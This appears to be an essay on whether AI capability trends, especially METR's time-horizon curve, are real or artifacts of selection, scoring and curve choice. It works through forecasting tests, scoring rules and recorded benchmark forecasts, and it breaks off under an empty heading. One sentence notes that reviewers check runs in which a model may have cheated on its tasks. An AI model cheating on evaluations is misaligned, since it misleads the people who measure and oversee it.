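# Real Trend or Artifact? Testing AI Capability Curves with Forecasts, New Tasks, Independent Suites and Simulation

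## Why a smooth curve may be an artifact, and what a test has to show

An AI capability curve plots some measure of what AI models can do against their release dates. The best-known one comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) found that the length of software task a leading model could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same distance, the models fall close to a straight line. R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. Kwa and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.96 or more, depending on the data and method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a critique of the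 METR result, reports 0.98.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's data, took the "strikingly clear trend line" as a sign that the measure captures something real. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's plot with helping to start the campaign for slowing AI development, and presume that it has also encouraged investors.

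The regularity may well be a real property of the technology. It may also be an artifact, meaning a pattern created by selection, scoring or analysis rather than by the technology. To tell which, we need to know something about how researchers make these curves.

### The time horizon and the capability index

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in units of human working time. METR's team assembled 170 tasks from three task suites (a task suite, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Sixty-six were single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a suite of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a suite of eight-hour research-engineering problems. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks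 against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. For each model the team fitted this curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) = 1/2. So the model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, and h is its 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

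Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is enough to calculate β. For p to be 0.8, the quantity inside σ has to be ln 4, or 1.39. At 15 minutes that quantity is β(ln 59 − ln 15), or 1.37β, so β is close to 1. On a two-hour task, the formula gives σ(ln 59 − ln 120) = σ(−0.71), a 33% chance of success. The chance is 94% on a four-minute task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

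The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

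The trend comes from a second step, a straight-line fit of log h against release date. If the line has slope b per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), or growth of about 3.3 times a year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first step doesn't use release dates. The horizon formula therefore doesn't force the models onto a line, which counts in the trend's favour.

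The other common measure is the capability index, which exists because suites saturate: models come so near the ceiling that the suite no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 suites into one scale with a formula of the same family:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the suite's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that suite rise with capability. A model whose C equals D scores 50%. The fit estimates all three at once from 1,324 scores by 179 models. Adding the same amount to every C and every D would change no prediction, so the team fixed the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a suite of common-sense sentence puzzles. GPT-4 has C = 1.60, which predicts a WinoGrande score of σ(1.60), or 83%. GPT-5 at its high setting has C = 2.65, which predicts 93%. The predicted scores differ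 by only ten points, despite a gap of about one unit in capability, because the suite is almost saturated. On a suite with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, the two models would score 26% and 50%.

A capability score of 2.65 has no meaning in itself, unlike 59 minutes of human work. The index also reduces every skill to one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not work that way, but they chose the simplification to see whether it would give informative results.

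### Three claims that readers take from one line

The most modest claim is that capability grew. A stronger one is that it grew at a constant rate. The strongest is that this constant rate is a law that will hold for models not yet released and tasks not yet written. Evidence for one of these claims can be very poor evidence for another.

AI capabilities have almost certainly grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the METR paper, reports that GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks, while OpenAI's o3 solved 65% of them and 40% of RE-Bench. That difference would remain under any choice of curve or weighting.

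The evidence for a constant rate is weaker. The original paper gave a doubling time of 212 days for the whole period, 191 days for models from 2023 onwards without the very short tasks, and about three months for 2024 models alone. In the later version, o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). METR's researchers thought a recent acceleration was possible but had too few models to separate it from noise. In the announcement that accompanied the original paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they said they were confident in a trend of "around 1-4 doublings per year". That range runs from a twofold to a sixteenfold rise each year, so they were much more confident in fast growth than in a particular rate.

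Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected, with 80% confidence, that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. But they attributed most of their uncertainty to whether the results carry over to real work and whether the growth rate will change, neither of which the interval accounts for.

An artifact can undermine the case for a law even when the growth is real. METR checked its trend on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real issues from open-source software projects. For 2024 models, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that suite, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. The team attributed the gap to the time ratings, which came from annotators estimating how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. The fit treated tasks rated "under 15 minutes" as 3.9 minutes long, but METR's contractors averaged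 33 minutes on the four they tried. Ratings that are too low on easy tasks reduce the horizons of weak models and so make the trend steeper. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about 60-fold on SWE-bench Verified and about sixfold on METR's tasks. The models improved on both suites, but if the team's diagnosis is right, the 70-day figure reflects the annotators' estimates more than the pace of AI.

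### Where a false regularity can come from

There are four main sources:

- Which models go on the plot. A plot that keeps only record-breakers can never turn downwards, however erratic the releases behind it.
- Which tasks go into the suite. A cluster of tasks that are long for people and easy for machines makes an ordinary improvement look like a leap.
- Which curve the analyst assumes. The early part of an S-shaped curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential.
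- What developers optimize for. If every company trains hard on programming, programming scores can climb steadily while other abilities lag.

All four could affect METR's line to some degree. The line is based on 11 frontier models, so it is close to a record series, which includes only models that beat every earlier one. METR also warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement. The fit seems to be looser when more models are included. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a line to 32 of METR's data points and got 0.88 for closeness of fit, but it used 80% horizons, so this figure is only roughly comparable with 0.96. A simulation could show how smooth a random process would look after the same selection.

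The most careful work on tasks is by Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed 26 models on METR's later, larger suite of 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on the plot. This undermines the idea that equal distances on the axis are equal steps in ability. The trend itself is less affected, because when they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, they got almost exactly METR's original picture. They state that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

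The choice of curve may not matter much for a single model's success curve, but it matters a great deal for the trend over time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic shape "a convenient functional form". A quite different shape gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. For the trend over time, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve instead of an exponential to 15 of METR's record-setting models. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's curve. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun.

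Developers' targets are the hardest of the four to see in the data. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said they chose software tasks because the tasks bear on the risks METR worries about, developers concentrate on them, and a computer can check the answers. He granted that developers' focus on software can lead to overestimates of what the same models do elsewhere, but suggested that general training methods might carry over to other fields fairly easily. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence in the errors of their index that the developers of Claude and Gemini optimize for different things. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a suite that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

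### Why a close fit to known data is weak evidence

If the time horizon doubled every ten months for three years and then every five months for three more, its growth rate would not be constant. Yet a single straight line fitted to evenly spaced models on a log scale would still have an R-squared of 0.97. R-squared compares the line's errors with the whole rise, and here the errors are at most one doubling while the rise is nearly 11 doublings, about the size of METR's. When a series rises this steeply, a high R-squared mostly reflects the size of the rise rather than a constant growth rate.

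The S-curve of Ge and colleagues illustrates the same point with real data. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted curve had to level off at roughly five hours or less. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a warning that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. New models exceeded the S-curve even though its error on the old data was much smaller than that of METR's curve. Ge and colleagues had disclaimed any forecast and wanted to show how fragile such fits are. They noted that the two error figures were not directly comparable, since METR had fitted its curve to logarithms and they had not. Their S-curve also had an extra parameter.

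Philosophers of science discuss this as prediction versus accommodation. A theory accommodates an observation if its author used that observation to build it, and predicts the observation if the author did not. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, start from the common intuition that successful prediction confirms a theory more than accommodation does. They attribute the difference to overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every known point by following the noise, and it will then predict the next point badly. They suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it has no safeguard against overfitting.

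By that standard METR's line does fairly well. It has two adjustable numbers for 11 models, and Kwa and colleagues rejected richer curves precisely because they feared overfitting. The line has even passed a modest test of prediction. The team first had a trend for models from 2023 onwards, and then wrote the very short tasks, without looking at model results, so that it could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The resulting long-run doubling time, 212 days, was close to the 191 days from the recent models. (In the later version the gap is wider, 207 days against 172, though still within the margin of error.)

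That test used old models, so whether it counts as prediction depends on the definition. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that the early literature asked whether the data came after the hypothesis, whereas many later authors ask whether the theorist designed the hypothesis to fit the data. The later definition is more useful here because it allows old data to serve as a test if nobody tuned the method to them, and it excludes forecasts whose authors had already seen the scores.

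Dellsén (2021) argues in the preprint *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to be manipulated or fabricated. This matters for capability curves because an organisation that publishes a forecast and then runs the measurements has some reason to want a particular answer, so it is better if somebody else measures the outcome.

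### What a severe test looks like

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. That is, P(pass | claim false) must be small. This standard applies to both predictions and fits.

METR's R-squared is a severe test of the claim that capability grew. If models had not improved, their time horizons would almost certainly not have risen in order of release from two seconds to 59 minutes. It is a weak test of whether the growth rate was constant, because R-squared would also have been high if the rate had doubled during that period. It does not test whether the trend is a law, because the fit included no later models or new kinds of task that could have contradicted it.

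Stricter tests exist, and they differ in which artifacts they can detect. In an advance forecast, someone publishes a prediction, its probabilities and the rule for settling it before anyone knows the outcome. In a backtest, researchers fit the method to data up to a past date and score it on later data. Fresh tasks are tasks written after the trend or the model appeared, or kept private. Independent suites come from other builders, with their own tasks and scoring. In a simulation, researchers generate histories from a null process, which lacks the supposed regularity, and count how often they look as regular as the real data.

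A forecast can come true even if the trend is an artifact. If METR's line were straight because of how METR selected models and tasks, and METR kept selecting them the same way, the next few points would also fall on the line. Targeting by developers is even harder to detect, because a company that trains its models for programming will also see them do well on new programming tasks by new authors. The table shows what each test can detect when done well.

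| Test | Which models | Which tasks | Which curve | Developers' targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance forecast | Partly, if the rule fixes which models count | No, on the same suite | Yes | No |
| Backtest | No | No | Yes, if nobody tuned the method on the later data | No |
| Fresh tasks | No | Yes, within the same field | No | Partly: training aimed at the old tasks |
| Independent suites | Partly, if they cover other models | Yes | Partly, if they use another scale | Partly, if they cover neglected fields |
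| Simulation | Yes | Partly, if it includes uneven task difficulty | Yes | No |

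## Writing a forecast in advance and scoring it

An advance forecast takes less work than the other tests because it needs no new tasks or simulation, but its wording must leave little room for dispute once the results are in. For example, on 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) restates the forecast as a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40.

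### What the forecaster has to fix beforehand

**The suite and its version.** A forecast that names only "METR's suite" leaves it unclear which version counts. METR released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, later that same January. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that it had more long tasks because the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR also removed flawed tasks. According to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*, the update raised METR's estimates of the speed of AI progress a lot.

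The method of calculation also matters, because different methods give different horizons for the same runs. METR's original method fits a separate slope β for each model. Nguyen and Fithian compared it with a variant in which all models share one slope, using 12 measures of how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The shared slope did better on 11 of them, and their own curved models did better still. Published figures can also change. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, and 11 days later it corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

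Cotra's question was about the longest horizon reported, so the answer depends partly on METR's workload. METR publishes a figure once a model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A model released on 20 December could have the longest horizon of any model and still miss the deadline. A forecast should therefore specify whether it counts models released by the deadline or only those with results reported by then.

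METR's testing choices can change a model's result. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, then runs every task six times within a limit on time and tokens (the units of text a model processes). Human reviewers look at runs in which the model may have cheated and can change the score. Cotra met the same problem in August, when *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions she had made in words rather than numbers. She left undecided the prediction that AI could organise a child's birthday party, partly because an agent might manage it only with more setup and computing expense than anyone would want for a party.

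METR reports the time horizon, but Cotra judged the ten verbal predictions herself, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The two models gave different answers on the birthday party prediction. Cotra had also given AI about a 20% chance of writing "a paper that could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By summer, AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and she announced that AI had reached the milestone. Several people replied that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper, and she now treats the outcome as ambiguous. A rule that required acceptance by a named journal would have taken longer to resolve but been much harder to dispute.

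Cotra set the deadline at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 December. Her three percentiles define the extremes less precisely. They put a fifth of the probability above 40 hours without distinguishing 60 hours from 600, so anyone who scores the forecast has to assume a shape for the distribution.

A forecaster needs a rule for scoring the forecast if the suite changes or disappears. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI forecasting ability, settles questions about statistical series on the latest available data, so a revision to the data changes the score. If a model skips one of these questions, it is given a forecast of 50%, which removes the incentive to answer only easy ones. A time-horizon question could use the last figure from the old suite, the first from the new one, or a conversion based on models that ran on both. Any of these would work if the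 forecaster chose it in advance. Cotra expected that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, and that adding them would change the mix of tasks somewhat, but she set no rule for that case.

### Four ways to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Karger and colleagues use this score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning it rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports f. The expected score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². Its derivative with respect to f is 2(f − q), so the expected score is lowest when f = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score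 of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.20 if they report 100%.

The log score is also proper:

L = −ln p

p is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For a continuous quantity such as a time horizon, p is the height of the forecast's probability density at the outcome. The log score is much harsher on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who had given it 10% scores 2.3 and one who had given it 1% scores 4.6. Their Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, are fairly close. A forecaster who had said 0% gets an infinite log score.

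The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to a whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less, y is the outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?" The integral adds these scores over all thresholds. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its distance from the outcome. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS also rewards probability placed nearby.

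Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals:

coverage = (1/n) Σ 1[lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ]

lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of interval i. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, so over many such forecasts about 60% of the outcomes should fall inside. One forecast can only hit or miss. Even with ten independent forecasts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 15 percentage points. Coverage is also easy to game, because it isn't a proper score. A forecaster could get exactly 60% by giving absurdly wide intervals six times out of ten and absurdly narrow ones the other four.

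### Why the score needs a baseline

A Brier score of 0.0025 sounds superb. But anyone could have earned it by giving 95% to "METR will report a longer horizon in 2026 than in 2025". What matters is whether the forecaster did better than a simple rule that needs no judgement:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse than the baseline. The simplest baseline is no change. In January the record was Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, so the no-change forecast is five hours.

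A growth baseline is much harder to beat, and its value depends on the doubling time assumed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Starting from five hours, a year of growth at those rates gives about 33, 20 and 17 hours. Cotra's own long-run extrapolation gave somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. Her median was therefore a compromise between growth baselines, so it had limited room to outperform them.

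Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of the index that Ho and colleagues describe, was even closer to its baseline. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what continuing that trend would give. If it comes true, that will be good evidence for the trend but hardly any evidence of her judgement. This isn't a drawback when testing a curve, because the trend is what we want to test. The trend then has to predict better than a forecast of no change or of a different growth rate.

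### Scoring Cotra's forecast before the year is over

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal curve, suits a quantity that grows by multiplication. Its centre here is ln 24. The 20th and 80th percentiles of a normal curve lie 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the median, so

σ = (ln 40 − ln 15) / (2 × 0.84) = 0.58

A horizon of h hours then falls at the percentile Φ(z), where z = (ln h − ln 24) / 0.58 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

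METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, the 12th percentile of Cotra's forecast, with ten months of the year left. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from below the 1st percentile of her distribution to the 96th, so METR was as uncertain about one existing model as she was about the rest of the year. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it, an outcome with less than a 1% chance under her January distribution.

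Nguyen and Fithian note that the old chart ends in May. Its 16-hour limit for reliable readings is only at the 24th percentile of the forecast. On 20 November METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure taken from The Information. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is at the 81st percentile and z is 0.88.

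The log score, calculated on the logarithm of the horizon, is ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2 = 0.37 + 0.39 = 0.76. The lowest possible score with this spread is 0.37. For a normal distribution the CRPS integral has an exact solution, in which φ is the normal density:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π] = 0.58 × 0.525 = 0.30

Two yes-or-no versions of the forecast get quite different scores. "More than 15 hours" had a probability of 80% and scores 0.04, while "more than 24 hours" had 50% and scores 0.25. We can't tell whether the forecast interval contained the result, because "about a working week" is right at the interval's edge. A result of 39 hours would fall inside it, but 41 would fall outside.

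The table compares Cotra's forecast with three baselines, each given the same spread as the forecast to keep the comparison fair. The columns are possible outcomes: the old suite's limit, the reported working week, and the lower end of Cotra's guess in March. The entries are CRPS values on the natural-log scale, so lower is better.

| Forecast (median) | 16 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
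| Cotra, January (24 hours) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| No change (5 hours) | 0.85 | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| Growth at the 2024 rate (20 hours) | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.28 |
| Growth at the early-2025 rate (33 hours) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

At 40 hours, Cotra's forecast has a skill of 83% against no change and 30% against growth at the 2024 rate. Its skill is negative against growth at the faster early-2025 rate, with a score nearly twice as bad as that baseline's. Her forecast was good, but extending the fastest recent trend would have done better. At 16 hours, the 2024 rate scores better than both the early-2025 rate and Cotra's forecast.

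These scores are provisional because METR could still report a longer horizon in the 26 days between 5 December and the end of the year. The bigger problem is that she didn't specify in her forecast which column to use. The suite she wrote about has no reliable reading above 16 hours, and the 40-hour figure comes from a suite that did not exist in January. According to Faisal, human times on the new suite are mostly estimates.

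ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On Cotra's distribution, that is enough to move an outcome from the median to the 92nd percentile with no change in the models. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A forecast of the doubling time on one fixed suite would therefore have been much easier to settle than a forecast of the longest horizon.

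### Many forecasts, few independent tests

GPT-6 Astra also matters for Cotra's forecast of the Epoch index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. If OpenAI had released it six months later, both the time horizon and the index might well have come out lower. One company's release schedule can therefore make both forecasts right or both wrong, so they are not fully independent tests.

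Statisticians often express this as an effective number of observations. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and even a hundred would give only as much as 1.25. Adding more suites or forecasters barely helps when the same few models determine all the answers. Forecasts for different years are better, but they aren't fully independent, because a long investment boom or a new training method can affect several years in a row.

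The same caution applies to Cotra's verbal predictions. In August she concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The ten tasks range from weddings to mathematics, but a handful of new models account for most of the results. She also noted that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI.

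### A stable artifact is predictable too

If METR's next ten data points all landed on a line drawn beforehand, nobody could say that the analyst had merely fitted noise, but a persistent artifact would produce the same result.

Training aimed at the suite is one way this could happen. *How to game the METR plot* points out that very few of METR's original tasks, apparently 14, were in the one-to-four-hour range. HCAST's published description also gives each task's topic. Several tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its measured horizon by training on similar contests. If developers did a little more of this with every release, the measured horizon would rise smoothly and forecasters could predict it well.

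ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could create an artifact without any optimization by developers, but would need more data from METR to check. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. If the measured time were proportional to the true time raised to the power 0.8, the whole curve would be compressed by a fifth on a log scale but would stay straight. A true doubling time of 100 days would appear as 125 days, and every forecast made from the 125-day line would succeed even though that doubling time was wrong.

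Bayes' rule gives the general form of the objection:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | real trend) / P(result | artifact)

If both explanations predict a horizon of 20 hours with the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Measuring 20 hours then doesn't change the odds between the explanations, even if the forecast was precise and scored well. An advance forecast is a severe test of whether a pattern will last, but it tests the cause of the pattern only if the rival causes would lead to different results.

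### Forecasting where the explanations disagree

The remedy is to forecast a quantity whose expected value depends on whether the trend is real or an artifact. If the suspected artifact is training aimed at a public suite, the obvious choice is the ratio of the best model's time horizon on that suite to its horizon on a private one. Suppose both horizons are five hours, and a year later the public horizon has quadrupled to 20 hours. If ability rose generally, the private horizon should also be 20 hours and the ratio 1. If one of the two doublings came from training towards the public tasks, the private horizon should be ten hours and the ratio 2.

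Let the measurement error in the logarithm of this ratio have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the measured ratio is 1.1, it favours general improvement by

exp{[(ln 1.1 − ln 2)² − (ln 1.1)²] / (2 × 0.3²)} ≈ 7

or about seven to one. The public horizon alone would have favoured neither explanation.

Noise can easily spoil this comparison. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 on the natural-log scale. If both suites had independent errors of that size, the same result would favour general improvement by only 1.2 to 1. Each suite needs many tasks of the relevant length, and the comparison has to start well before saturation. The suites also need to match in everything except publicity. One way to do this is to write all the tasks together, release a random half, and run both halves with the same scaffold and budget. The private half must stay private during testing,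 so METR requires zero data retention from the companies that run open models on its private tasks.

Comparing results on public and private tasks would not reveal the bias from having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, because both sets would share it. To test for that bias, one could have the same people attempt short and long tasks and forecast whether this changes the doubling time. If the concern is that the plot includes only record-breaking models, forecasting the performance of a typical new release would be more informative than forecasting the record again.

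*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style horizons and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates that the gap is growing. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in tests at the research group Epoch AI, none of six models, including the two that top the Epoch index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

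The trend can be real even if the gap is large, because real work may be harder by a constant factor while both horizons double at the same rate. A growing ratio between the horizons would be stronger evidence of an artifact, but only if the work stays comparable. Staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured workplace horizon. Some jobs may also be impossible as set, and if these made up more than a fifth of the jobs at every length, no model could reach 80% success at any length. A useful forecast for 2027 would therefore use a sample of workplace tasks fixed now and give a probability distribution for the ratio of benchmark horizon to workplace horizon at the end of that year. It would also specify in advance which ratios would be evidence against the trend.

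## How recorded forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

An accurate forecast supports a trend only if the forecaster made it by extending that trend. If they used another method, its accuracy shows good judgment instead. So for each set of forecasts, we need to know how people made them as well as how accurate they were.

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and about 52% by 2025, but it was 50.3% by 30 June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They did better on video recognition (73.0% expected, 75.3%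 achieved) and were slightly too optimistic about image classifiers' resistance to manipulated images (70.4% expected, 66.6% achieved).

The MATH result shouldn't count against trend extrapolation, because researchers had tested so few models on MATH that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Hypermind also limited how wide some forecasts could be, and the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline.

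A larger tournament found the same bias on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had a clear answer by June 2023. For each one, Prieto calculated how much probability the crowd had put on results at or below the true one. If forecasts are unbiased, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and over the whole tournament they did. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and the two errors cancelled out. (It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that could be chance.)

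The forecasts weren't very good overall. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Higher is better on this scale, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. Prieto also doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The benchmark result is more useful here, but it could mean either that the forecasters extended past trends and progress sped up, or that they expected less progress than the trends implied.

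### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most detailed record is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. All questions were optional. The five benchmark questions asked participants to predict the best score by the end of 2025.

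Two of the suites, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, also appear in METR's time-horizon work. RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The results come from Epoch AI, which analysed them with the organisers. Where the starting score has two values, the second is from after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

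| Suite | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 / 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% / 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% / 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasts have a good record. On the four suites with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points from the later starting scores and by 40 from the earlier ones, so the median forecast's error was 67% to 75% smaller. The advantage was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified alone, where the median forecast missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change from 71.7% would have missed by 9.

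Percentage points also understate the SWE-bench miss, because scores near the ceiling have little room to move. The ratio of successes to failures is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the SWE-bench forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.7 and the OSWorld forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.8, so the two were almost equally wrong. The Cybench forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8.

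About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five suites, 81% of these 684 intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% expected. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than 684 independent results would be, because there were only five outcomes. When one landed near the middle of the crowd's range, nearly everyone's interval contained it.

### What complicates the result

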